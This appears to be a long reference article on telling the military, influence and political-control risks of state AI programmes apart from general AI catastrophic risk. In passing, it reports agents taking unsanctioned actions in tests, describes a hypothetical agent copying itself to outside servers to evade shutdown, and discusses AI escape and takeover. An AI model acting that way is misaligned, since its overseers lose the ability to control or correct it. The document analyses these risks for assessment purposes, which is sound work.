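# Assessing the military, influence and political-control risks of state AI programmes separately from general AI catastrophic risk

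## State AI programmes and the general risks of AI

Governments use artificial intelligence to fight, spy, police their own populations and shape opinion abroad. AI also poses risks that have little to do with any government. For example, a model can help a terrorist or fail in ways its makers did not foresee. Anyone assessing a state's AI programme has to deal with both kinds of risk, which are easy to confuse because they involve the same models and often the same companies.

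A state AI programme consists of the AI systems a government builds, buys, directs or can compel others to supply, and how it uses them. Some governments run their own laboratories. The government-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory trains the InternLM family of language models. Governments also buy from companies. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Some governments can also legally compel companies to help. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organisation and citizen to assist the intelligence services. The United States has a narrower power under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require firms to put defence orders ahead of other orders.

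The definition of a state AI programme becomes broad if it counts the state's power to compel developers. China's programme would then include every Chinese developer's models, even a shopping assistant that no official has ever looked at. An assessor therefore needs to say whether the state uses a given system or could only demand it.

### General risks

General AI catastrophic risk is the chance that advanced AI causes very large harm, regardless of which government develops or holds it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contains the nearest thing to an agreed list. It is a review by more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, China among them. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

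Malicious use, or misuse, is harm that people do with an AI system that works as they intend. An example would be a novice making a pathogen by following a model's laboratory instructions. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models could help a novice do this.

A malfunction is a failure of the system itself. Most are mundane, such as an invented fact or faulty code. The extreme case is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot correct or stop it. For example, an agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) could copy itself onto outside servers and keep working after its developer tries to shut it down. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the ability to pose this risk, but their evidence stops before December 2025. *Mapping General-Purpose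 AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute and two leading developers each published accounts in July 2026 of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. These events fall far short of loss of control, but they involve the kind of behaviour that raises concern about it.

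Systemic risks come from the wide use of AI across society, even when each system works properly and each user means well. For example, employment and wages could fall if AI automates a large share of office tasks, though economists disagree about by how much.

Many of these harms, such as a scam or a lost job, would not be catastrophic, and only the severe ones in each category count towards general AI catastrophic risk. The categories also group harms by how they arise, not by who causes them. Under cyberattacks, for instance, Bengio and colleagues discuss criminal groups and state-associated attackers together. They covered only risks at the frontier of general-purpose AI and left wider concerns, including human rights, to other assessments. None of their eight sections on risks is specifically about military use or a government's control of its own population, so assessing a state's AI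 programme requires a second list of risks.

### What states do with AI

Military use covers anything armed forces do with AI, from sorting satellite images to steering drones. Buying a model rarely changes much by itself, so much of the subject is military adaptation, in which armed forces adopt AI, often commercial AI, and change their methods to suit it.

An influence operation is a deceptive attempt to sway opinion or politics that hides who is behind it. For example, a foreign ministry would be running one if it posted a press release under the names of a thousand invented citizens instead of its own.

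Political control means a government monitoring, censoring, deterring or punishing its own population to prevent opposition. Entrenchment is a lasting fall in the chance that anyone can remove a ruling party or ruler. Political control may or may not produce entrenchment, since a regime whose police watch everybody can still fall to a coup or a split among its leaders.

Any of these can be misuse in the sense given above, since the systems may work exactly as their operators intend. They belong on a separate list because the harm depends on what a particular government wants and what can restrain it.

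### Why the separation matters

Two facts about Chinese models show the difference. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested for hacking ability. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to break into a system. The second fact is that Chinese rules forbid public chatbots from producing content that undermines the state.

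The missing safeguards result from a developer's choice, and a developer in Paris could have made the same one. Anyone with a weak network is a possible victim, and better safeguards or faster patching would help. A government ordered the censorship, which mostly harms Chinese users. Making the model more reliable would not help them and would probably make it censor more effectively.

Measures against a state's AI programme can also leave the general risks of AI unaddressed. Denying advanced chips to China may slow its armed forces, but it does not protect against a loss of control in a California data centre. Countries with no leading developer of their own remain exposed whichever rival is ahead. Schwab and colleagues write that the most capable models come mostly from the United States and China, while the risks "land globally".

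In public debate, people often use one kind of risk as evidence for the other. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), a typical case, moves within a few lines from a warning by the Five Eyes intelligence alliance about AI that could cripple governments, to the possibility that foreign models have fewer guardrails, to the Chinese company Alibaba's alleged state ties, which it denies. The first claim concerns the power of the technology, the second a developer's precautions, and only the third a government.

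Specialists also mix the two kinds of risk. In *Red Lines*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Remler (2026) says that some of the risks are inherent in any capable model without adequate safeguards, and that the most significant ones come from China's political system. Yet one of the most striking figures in his summary is that agents built on models from the Chinese firm DeepSeek are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. This is a security weakness that would worry a buyer just as much if the developer were Canadian, and by itself it is not evidence of what Beijing intends. The US government has assigned both questions to one office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is responsible for measuring what rival countries' models can do and looking for "malign foreign influence" arising from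 their use.

The risks of state AI programmes cannot always be separated from the general risks of AI. Mixed risks arise only, or mostly, when a state's aims combine with the technology's faults, as when an army rushes an unreliable system into service during a crisis.

### Chinese law and institutions

Most published evidence on state AI programmes concerns China, and it takes some knowledge of Chinese institutions for granted.

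The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed force of the Chinese Communist Party, whereas most countries' armies belong to the state. It answers to the Central Military Commission, whose chairman, Xi Jinping, is also the party's general secretary. Defending the country is therefore harder to distinguish from defending the party's rule in China than in a country where the army must serve whichever party wins an election.

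Military-civil fusion is a Chinese national strategy to remove the barriers between civilian innovation and military use, so that the PLA can use commercial advances in AI. In 2017 the leadership made it a national priority, and the government's New Generation AI Development Plan called for transfer in both directions between military and civilian research. Remler concedes that "practical friction" slows the PLA's adoption of commercial technology, so the strategy is not a reliable description of what happens in practice.

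China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with" the state's intelligence work. A cybersecurity law that took effect the same year adds a duty to cooperate with the security services. Remler judges that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political freedom to refuse a request from the Communist Party.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI regulate the models directly. Together with 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, they require AI systems to "reflect socialist core values" and to refuse to generate content that "subverts state power", and they give the authorities access to training data and model parameters. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, keeps a register of AI products offered to the public. Developers must submit documentation and pass a security assessment before launch.

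All this establishes what a firm must do if the state asks, but not that the state asked or that the firm complied. Remler's statement that any Chinese company "can function as an instrument of state power" likewise describes a possibility. Showing that a named company handed over data or built a tool for the security services requires evidence such as a contract, a leaked document or a technical trace. Such evidence is hard to get, partly because the intelligence law also imposes secrecy on those who help. A lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence of innocence, but it is not evidence of guilt either. An assessment that concludes a firm helped the state needs a source beyond the firm's legal duty to do so.

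### Open weights and distillation

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Many American developers keep their weights private and let customers use the model only through the developers' own servers, where they can watch for abuse and cut users off. Chinese developers have more often published their weights. Anyone can then run and alter these "open-weight" models without the developer's knowledge.

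Bengio and colleagues see large benefits in open models for research and for users with little money. They also point out that nobody can recall an open model after its release, that users can remove its safeguards more easily, and that its misuse is harder to trace. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes the UK institute's warning that the hacking capabilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

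Open weights also reduce a state's control over models developed there. If a company in Nairobi runs a Chinese model on its own machines, Beijing cannot switch it off, and the company need not send any data to China. The copy still carries any political slant or security flaw from training. Publishing a model therefore makes it less useful to its home government for spying, and more useful to everyone else, including rival armies and criminals.

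Distillation is the training of a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer puts many questions to the stronger model and trains its own model to give similar answers, at a fraction of what the original cost. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but doing it to a competitor's model without permission is disputed. Remler describes this as one way the Chinese party-state seeks an advantage. In the summer of 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. The Decoder thought the test results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 fitted the charge, since the model was much weaker at hacking than its general reputation suggested. This evidence is at most suggestive, because a model can be weak at hacking for other reasons. Even proven distillation by a company would leave open whether the state had any part in it.

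### Where American and Chinese models stand

In autumn 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones, though the size of the gap varied considerably between tests.

Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into a single index. In late October Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57. The top Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 46. The two best models whose weights were already public, both Chinese, each scored 32, according to 杨 (2026) in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, for the Chinese news site DoNews. On 5 December a new Chinese model, MiniMax M4, scored 47, roughly level with Kimi, as the news site 凤凰网 reported in *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and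 Google had all released stronger models by then, so the gap between Chinese models and the leaders had probably not shrunk.

By other measures, American and Chinese models look almost level. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the two countries' top models at 2.7%. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily, reported a gap of around 3%, the lowest on record.

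The content of the tests is part of the explanation. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October, it moved 60% of the weight to tests with private questions or hidden answers, which developers cannot train for. The best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model rose from 3 points to 12. The revision also gave more weight to long practical tasks, so nobody can say how much of the increase came from secrecy alone. But the models had not got worse, and the measured gap quadrupled because the tests changed, so it is a poor basis for precise claims.

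Kimi K3 shows the same thing in a single model. When it was released, *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reported that it had finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in the text ranking run by Arena, a site where users vote between models' answers. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on 41 real flaws in the engine behind the Chrome browser, and it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which gives an attacker control of the target. The strongest American models did so for 20 of the 41 on average, though the testers had switched off those models' safeguards to measure their full ability. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the American models reached step 28.5.

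Estimates in months are easier to compare. Epoch AI, a research group, found that Chinese models trailed US models by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14. CAISI estimated a lag of eight months for DeepSeek V4, from spring 2026 (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). DeepSeek conceded three to six months, as the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) noted. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months, and pointed to export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation. Most of these estimates fall between three and nine months, and there is little reason to trust a narrower range.

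The gap between American and Chinese systems also affects the two kinds of risk differently. Loss of control is mainly a worry about the most capable systems, which are currently American, but a censor or propagandist can do a great deal with a year-old model. Remler argues on similar grounds that governments should measure what Chinese systems can already do and pay less attention to how far behind they are.

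## How to tell whether a risk comes from the state or from the technology

Two thought experiments will sort most risks. The government test is whether the harm would remain if a government under effective legal and electoral limits held the same technology. The technology test is whether the harm would remain if the same government had AI that reliably did what its operators wanted. Both tests, and the arithmetic that goes with them, were devised for this reference and are not an established method.

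A risk comes from the state if constraining the government would remove the harm but making the AI reliable would not, and from the technology if the reverse is true. If either change alone would remove the harm, the risk is mixed, because the harm depends on both the state's aims and the technology's faults. If the harm would remain even after both changes, the cause is usually private users or rivalry between states, and the risk counts as a general one.

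The tests need two conventions. The operator is whoever runs the model, such as a company serving customers from its own computers or anyone who has downloaded open weights. Only the harm that AI adds should count, so if an army would have attacked anyway with the same result, its planning software added no harm.

### Six cases

Automated censorship is a state risk. Suppose a ministry orders every chatbot in the country to deny that a massacre took place. Courts and voters with real power over the ministry would probably stop the order, so constraining the government would remove most of the harm. More reliable AI would increase the harm, because the model would deny the massacre every time and users would find fewer ways to get around the denial. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that the methods developers use to align a model (to make it behave as they intend) serve any purpose.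 The same training can make a model refuse to explain bomb-making or refuse to discuss Tiananmen.

The risk is harder to classify when a general staff uses AI to plan the invasion of a neighbour and gets a better plan than its officers would have produced. Reliable AI again makes the risk worse. But elected governments also start wars and use AI in them. Remler cites reports that Anthropic's Claude models helped the US armed forces choose targets in Iran in 2026. Legal limits on going to war would make the invasion less likely without ruling it out, so the risk comes mostly from the state, though part of it could come from any government.

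The government test is weaker still for a covert persuasion campaign abroad. In February 2026 OpenAI described an account linked to Chinese law enforcement that had tried to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. Courts and elections mainly protect a government's own citizens, and Japanese voters cannot remove a foreign official, though a government that had to explain such a campaign to its legislature might drop it. The technology test depends on who runs the model. OpenAI ran the model here and banned the account, so a perfectly reliable ChatGPT would have refused to help. The planners could then have downloaded an open-weight model and run it themselves, and a reliable model would have helped them. The campaign is therefore a state risk, though reliable AI gives some protection while the planners depend on a model that someone else runs.

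A terrorist who uses an open-weight model to help make a pathogen is a case of misuse, which is a general risk. Constraining a government would not help, since no government is involved. Making AI more reliable would not help either, because the terrorist runs the model and it does what he wants. It would be a state risk if a state had deliberately equipped him, but publishing a model for everyone is not the same as arming a particular group.

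A model that escapes its operators is a technology risk almost by definition, since AI that did what its operators wanted would not escape. The danger exists even under a constrained government. The nineteen unsanctioned actions that the UK AI Security Institute recorded in July 2026 happened in an elected government's own tests. But a state's aims can make an escape more likely or more damaging, and that part of the risk comes from both the state and the technology. Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that rivalry pushes states to field autonomous hacking agents before fully testing them. They expect states to design these agents to attack electricity, fuel and water supplies, so one that ran out of control could do far more damage than an office assistant that did the same.

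Finally, imagine that an AI warning system reports missiles that are not there, and the country launches its own in response. Reliable AI would prevent the false alarm and therefore the war. A constrained government would still get the false alarm, but might avoid the war if the law required officers to check the report against other sensors and a civilian to approve any launch. Either change could prevent the harm, so the risk is mixed. This assumes that the legal limits cover the decision to fire, since an elected government that delegated that decision to a machine would be no safer than a dictatorship that did the same.

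### The arithmetic

In most of these cases the honest answer is that the harm would shrink, and it helps to ask by how much. Let H(g,t) be expected harm, meaning the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, in a fixed unit and over a fixed period. The letter g is 0 for a constrained government and 1 for the actual one. The letter t is 0 for reliable technology and 1 for technology with its present faults. The increase in harm over the baseline H(0,0) then splits into three parts:

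- State part = H(1,0) − H(0,0)
- Technology part = H(0,1) − H(0,0)
- Mixed part = H(1,1) − H(1,0) − H(0,1) + H(0,0)

Here is an example with invented numbers.

| | Reliable technology (t = 0) | Present faults (t = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained government (g = 0) | 2 | 5 |
| Actual government (g = 1) | 10 | 25 |

The state part is 10 − 2 = 8, the technology part is 5 − 2 = 3, and the mixed part is 25 − 10 − 5 + 2 = 12. With the baseline of 2, they add up to the actual harm of 25. The baseline is above zero because it includes harm from the terrorist with his open-weight model and from the wars that constrained governments would fight anyway.

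The two tests start from the actual world, where harm is 25. Constraining the government reduces harm to 5, removing 20 (the state part plus the mixed part). Making the technology reliable reduces it to 10, removing 15 (the technology part plus the mixed part). The two reductions add up to 35, more than the total harm, because both include the mixed part of 12, which either change would remove. One analyst could therefore say that the government accounts for 80% of the risk and another that faulty technology accounts for 60%, and both would be right. Reporting how much harm each change would remove is better than dividing the blame into shares.

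Epidemiologists use the same formula to study two causes of a disease together and call the result the interaction contrast, as *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* explains. According to *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a reporting guide for medical researchers, whether two causes appear to interact can depend on whether one measures differences or ratios. In the example above, the actual government multiplies harm by five whether the technology is reliable (2 to 10) or faulty (5 to 25), so someone working in ratios would find no interaction. Differences suit policy better because they show how much harm an intervention would prevent, but a large mixed part does not by itself reveal how the two causes work together.

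The mixed part can also be negative. Suppose the invented numbers for the censoring ministry are now H(0,0) = 0, H(1,0) = 10, H(0,1) = 1 and H(1,1) = 7. The mixed part is then 7 − 10 − 1 + 0 = −4. Under this government, the public is better off with faulty censorship software than with reliable software, because the faults let some forbidden material through.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) makes a similar argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as hypothetical AI that surpasses people at practically every kind of intellectual work. An AGI that pursues its own goals may take power from humanity, but a few people could use one that faithfully pursues its operators' goals to set up a dictatorship, which they could not do with a system they did not control. The paper argues that some ways of aligning AI could in principle avoid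 this trade-off, but that many current techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. If this is right, an assessor cannot assume that safer technology makes a dangerous government less dangerous.

Assessors will seldom have actual figures, because only H(1,1) describes the world as it is. They can get some idea of H(0,1) from a country with stronger courts that uses the same product, and of H(1,0) from how the government being assessed uses older tools that already work well. Both comparisons are imperfect, because countries differ in many other ways and old tools do less than new ones. Often the best an assessor can do is label the four cells low, medium or high, but that can be enough to show which change would help more.

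### Accident, misuse and structure

Most published schemes sort risks by their immediate cause, commonly as accidents or misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this division misses a great deal. An accident happens when a system behaves in a way nobody intended, and the natural remedy is a more careful or competent engineer. Misuse happens when somebody uses a system unethically, and the remedy is to change that person's motives or cut off their access. Both remedies target one person or organisation. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a structural perspective for risks that would stay much the same even if any one of those involved behaved differently.

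One of their examples is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike. AI might help a rival find submarines and mobile missiles that used to be safe. A government with purely defensive aims could then feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, before it lost those weapons, even if nobody had misused AI and every system worked.

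This danger remains under both of the tests above. A more constrained government would still fear for its submarines, and more reliable tracking would increase that fear. The tests change one government at a time, so they cannot identify a risk that comes from the rivalry between two governments. When harm remains under both tests and no private wrongdoer explains it, the assessor should also ask whether it would remain if the rivals changed course together, for instance under a treaty.

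Rivalry affects the false alarm in the same way. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary whom Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote, said that America would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". An elected government could therefore give up its own safeguards because it feared a rival without any.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also show how easily an investigator can stop too early. An Uber self-driving car involved in a fatal crash in 2018 had detected the victim in time to stop, but engineers had switched off its emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. When a military system fails, an assessor should ask whether someone's decision contributed to the failure, who made it, and why.

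*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that builds on this work, treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, including accidents and misuse, rather than as a separate category. A comment on the post points out that the law recognises several steps between intent and accident, including recklessness and negligence. These steps matter for states. If a police force knows its face-recognition system often picks the wrong person and still makes arrests based on it, the wrongful arrests are not accidents. In the terms used here, that is a mixed risk, because the harm needs both the system's errors and a government free to ignore them.

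### Sorting by many features at once

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) covers six catastrophic risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. It describes each by seven features: whether anyone intends the harm, whether the AI succeeds or fails at its task, whether a human or an AI causes the harm, whether one agent or several are involved, whether the causal path is simple or full of feedback, whether the effects also reach outsiders, and whether the harm is direct or a knock-on effect.

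The scheme is good at matching risks with remedies. It matches intended harms with checks on customers, for example, and unintended ones with analysis of what failed. But none of the seven features concerns which government is acting or what limits it faces. The scheme classes a dictator, an elected president and a lone terrorist alike as humans who intend harm. Chin lists AI surveillance that could support authoritarian regimes as a risk similar to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, because the two have the same features. The government test separates these two risks, since effective courts and elections would prevent much of the surveillance but do little about the terrorist.

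Chin's distinction between success and failure resembles the technology test, but the two give different results for loss of control. Chin classes a sudden AI takeover as a case of competence, because the system carries out its plans very well. Under the technology test it is a fault, because the operators did not want it to happen.

Two other recent schemes have the same gap. They would help someone studying AI risk in general, but assessing a particular state's programme also requires asking what restrains the government. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes the AI Risk Repository, a large collection of existing classifications, which sorts causes by who or what acts, whether the act is intentional, and when it happens. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes harm that AI drives itself, harm that it enables people to do, and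 harm that arises from how people, institutions and machines interact, and warns that these categories overlap.

### The CNAS framework

Remler's study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) starts from the state. It sorts the risks of advanced Chinese AI to US national security by three "domains", or kinds of strategic capability, and two "vectors", or routes to harm. The vectors are "state instrumentalization", in which the Chinese Communist Party uses AI directly, and "proliferation and dependency", in which the spread of Chinese systems around the world benefits the party.

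| Domain | State instrumentalization | Proliferation and dependency |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetic (force or the threat of it) | Military modernization: AI in weapons, command, intelligence and hacking | Proxy empowerment: open weights and weak guardrails help hostile states and groups |
| Cognitive (beliefs and perceptions) | Information control: surveillance, censorship and influence operations | Systemic presence: systems abroad open routes to data and spread the party's ideas |
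| Economic-technological (resources and markets) | Industrial dominance: self-sufficiency and an edge in strategic industries | Economic leverage: foreign dependence creates chances for coercion |

Remler says the framework focuses on risks that "flow from CCP rule". He leaves to a separate body of research uncontrolled autonomous behaviour and other risks that may not be unique to China, except where they intersect with conditions specific to China. The same think tank had made a similar distinction before, when CNAS (2025) announced a report by Bill Drexel on US-Chinese competition that treated "state power" and "catastrophic risks" as distinct though related subjects.

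The results of the two tests vary across the cells of the table. Information control is largely a state risk. Military modernization is partly one, for the reasons given above about offensives. Industrial dominance is not, because a democratic China would also want to lead in robotics and manufacturing, and American firms would lose just as many sales to it. Economic leverage becomes harmful when a government is prepared to use it, so the state's aims matter. Proxy empowerment needs no action by the Chinese government. Remler writes that the spread of Chinese systems creates some dangers "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

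### Objections

Critics say the proxy empowerment cell counts a developer's weak safeguards as a state risk. A terrorist could do the same things with the model if a Danish company had published it. Remler concedes that American open-weight models share one of the weaknesses he describes, which is that further training on harmless scientific data can bring out malicious behaviour. He discussed the poor safeguards of Chinese models again in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), also as part of an argument about China.

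His best reply is that the Chinese state helps cause the weakness. Chinese regulations nominally require safeguards against biological misuse, but Remler found no Chinese technical paper on a model that mentioned testing for it. Regulators take political content more seriously. Developers must train their models to refuse certain prompts, and Ball and Hackemann cite a report that about half of these are about political ideology and criticism of the party. A different government might have put that effort into preventing biological misuse.

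A different government might have required stronger safeguards of a Chinese model's developer, but the record of other governments is discouraging. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions, including Brazil, Chile and the European Union, and found that only the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. A Chinese model's weak safeguards therefore belong with the general risks unless there is evidence that Chinese policy caused them.

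Another complaint is that the framework treats only a rival's programme as dangerous. It does not cover harm by the United States, and Remler contrasts Chinese systems with technology "built under the rule of law". Chinese scholars make the reverse accusation. Xiao, in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, writes that leading American AI firms now function partly "as instruments of strategic policy", much as Remler says of Chinese firms. Ball and Hackemann report that the Trump administration has pressed technology companies to remove instructions about diversity from their models.

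In Remler's defence, he set out to assess threats to one country, and such an assessment need not cover that country's own conduct. He is also right that the systems differ, since a company cannot appeal to an independent court when Chinese authorities demand its data. But that is a reason to measure how well the limits on each government work, not to exempt one government from the test. In the arithmetic, g stands for the actual government, whichever it is. An assessor can run the tests on Washington's programme by asking what harm would disappear if American courts, Congress and voters restrained it more effectively.

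Sorting risks by country also makes it easy to overlook a government's concern about general risks. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping called for "early warning and emergency response systems" for AI in July 2026. A speech is weak evidence of what a government will do. Still, a government can censor its citizens and also want to prevent a loss of control over AI, and assessors should be able to record both.

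A more basic difficulty is that no real government fits the constrained baseline. Elected governments wage war, keep secrets and pressure companies, and few have many AI laws that restrain them or anyone else. Only 22% of the provisions on general-purpose AI that Schwab and colleagues catalogued were in binding law, and almost none of the official bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on what they found. An assessor who uses an imaginary baseline can make the share of risk attributed to the state as large as they like by assuming a better government.

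It is best to define the baseline by specific limits on state power rather than by a model country. For a police surveillance system, an assessor might specify that a court can order it switched off, that legislators can read the contract, and that voters can remove the minister responsible. Each of these limits exists somewhere, even if no country has all of them working well. The assessor can then add the limits one at a time and see which would reduce the harm. Two assessors who choose different limits will still attribute different shares of the risk to the state, so each should publish their list with the result.

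## What the available evidence can and cannot show

Armed forces, censors and intelligence services keep most of their work secret, so an assessor seldom knows exactly what a state is doing with AI. Remler concedes that unclassified sources cannot fully establish how ready Chinese AI is for military use. Outsiders usually have only fragments, such as a tender, a patent, some leaked files or a warning from a rival government. An assessor can easily read too much into a fragment, so it helps to grade each one before using it.

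### Six grades of evidence

The grades run from an intention to a result.

| Grade | What the evidence shows | What would raise the claim to the next grade |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | An official or a plan has named a goal | A notice asking suppliers for a particular system |
| Purchase notice | A buyer wants the system | An award record giving the supplier, price and date |
| Contract | A supplier has agreed to provide it | A delivery record, or the software running on a unit's network |
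| Deployment | The intended users have it | Logs, outputs or witnesses showing that they used it for real work |
| Use | They have used it for real work | A comparison with similar work done without it |
| Measured effect | The AI changed the result by a known amount | (Highest grade) |

American military AI shows how the upper grades of evidence differ. The Pentagon's 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI are contracts. Press reports that Claude helped to choose targets in Iran are evidence of use. Remler adds that this help enabled strikes on more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but that figure is only a count of targets. To measure Claude's effect, someone would have to estimate how many targets the same staff would have hit without it.

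A state unit could download an open-weight model such as DeepSeek and use it without publishing a notice or signing a contract. The lack of a contract is therefore weaker evidence that a state has not deployed DeepSeek than that it has not deployed a fighter jet.

The grade also does not show whether the evidence is genuine. A server log would be evidence of use, but someone may have forged it. An assessor should separately record what the evidence would show if it were genuine and how likely it is to be genuine.

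Some activities also leave more public evidence than others. Anyone with an account can test what a Chinese chatbot refuses to discuss, so claims about censorship can reach the higher grades fairly easily. A hacking unit uses the same model on a closed network. If an assessor has strong evidence of censorship but only procurement tenders as evidence of hacking, the difference may be because censorship is easier to observe.

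### How each kind of source can mislead

Purchase notices show what a military wants to buy, which may differ from what it gets. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) uses thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 as a guide to its "priorities and ambitions". Bids can fail, budgets can shrink, and an officer may name a fashionable model mainly to please a superior. Public notices probably also leave out the most sensitive purchases. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre behind the study, recommends continued monitoring to catch "early signs of operational deployment". Award records are stronger evidence. For *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), CSET researchers examined nearly 350 AI-related equipment contracts that the PLA and state-owned defence companies had awarded in 2020.

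Inventors and researchers are rewarded for describing something new, whether or not any soldier uses it. Remler cites patents from Beihang University, a PLA research partner, that use DeepSeek to improve the decisions of drone swarms. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Chinese researchers had used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train AI for defence purposes. Both are evidence of work on an idea rather than just a stated aim, but they don't show that any unit has asked to buy the result. Researchers can also be frank about weaknesses in their papers. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 Chinese-language articles from 2020 to 2022, in which many researchers worried that the PLA was behind the US military. They may have been right, though researchers who give such warnings are often also seeking funding.

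An article in the PLA Daily, the Chinese armed forces' official newspaper, shows what the authorities were willing to publish, and a change in the newspaper's wording can signal a change in policy. Such articles are poor evidence about equipment. Official newspapers may also select favourable figures. China Daily had an obvious reason to report the 3% gap between Chinese and American models rather than a less flattering measure. The same caution applies to Pentagon press releases.

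Leaks can reach the higher grades because they may include contracts, manuals and logs. But a leaker chooses what to release, a rival intelligence service may have planted forgeries, and a company may have exaggerated in its own slides to impress clients. The best check is to compare the files with records the leaker did not control. WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese business, did this with more than 12,000 files that leaked in November 2025 from KnownSec, a Chinese cybersecurity firm. It combined them with ownership and procurement records, and reported that a KnownSec subsidiary had won dozens of contracts with PLA cyber units.

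Unlike most other outsiders, AI companies can observe real use, but only among their own users. OpenAI could detect the planned campaign against Japan's prime minister because the planners used ChatGPT. If propagandists switched to open-weight models, company reports would contain fewer cases even if the number of campaigns did not fall.

Rival governments and contractors gain from alarm because it can justify a budget, an export control or a subscription. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, used PLA purchasing documents to argue for chip controls shortly before a congressional committee was due to discuss them in April 2026. In June, WireScreen announced that the PLA had been acquiring Nvidia's most powerful chips, an announcement that also advertised its database. These interests are reasons to check whether the conclusions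 go further than the documents support, though they do not make the documents false.

### Grading the House committees' report

On 20 November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives published the results of a joint investigation into Chinese AI models. The press release, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), is subtitled "China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models". The investigation was mostly about American companies. Over seven months the committees gathered documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also received classified briefings.

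The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) lists five main findings in the report's contents. None is about Chinese military purchasing, which the report uses as supporting evidence. The two Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, were also promoting a policy. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, counted 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

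The Indian news agency IANS described the military claims one by one in *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). The grades for these claims follow.

| Date | Claim | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A notice called for Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network | Purchase notice |
| January 2026 | The PLA asked for servers able to run Qwen and DeepSeek, for an "intelligent command information system" | Purchase notice |
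| May 2026 | A request for comments named DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models, to run without internet access and help develop software and agents | Between stated aim and purchase notice |
| 2 July 2026 | A notice called for DeepSeek or Qwen to help with medical records and clinical decisions | Purchase notice |
| 10 July 2026 | A notice specified DeepSeek for a cyber training range | Purchase notice |
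| Most recently August 2026 | People associated with a PLA cyber unit visited Zhipu's headquarters | Contact, which is below all six grades |

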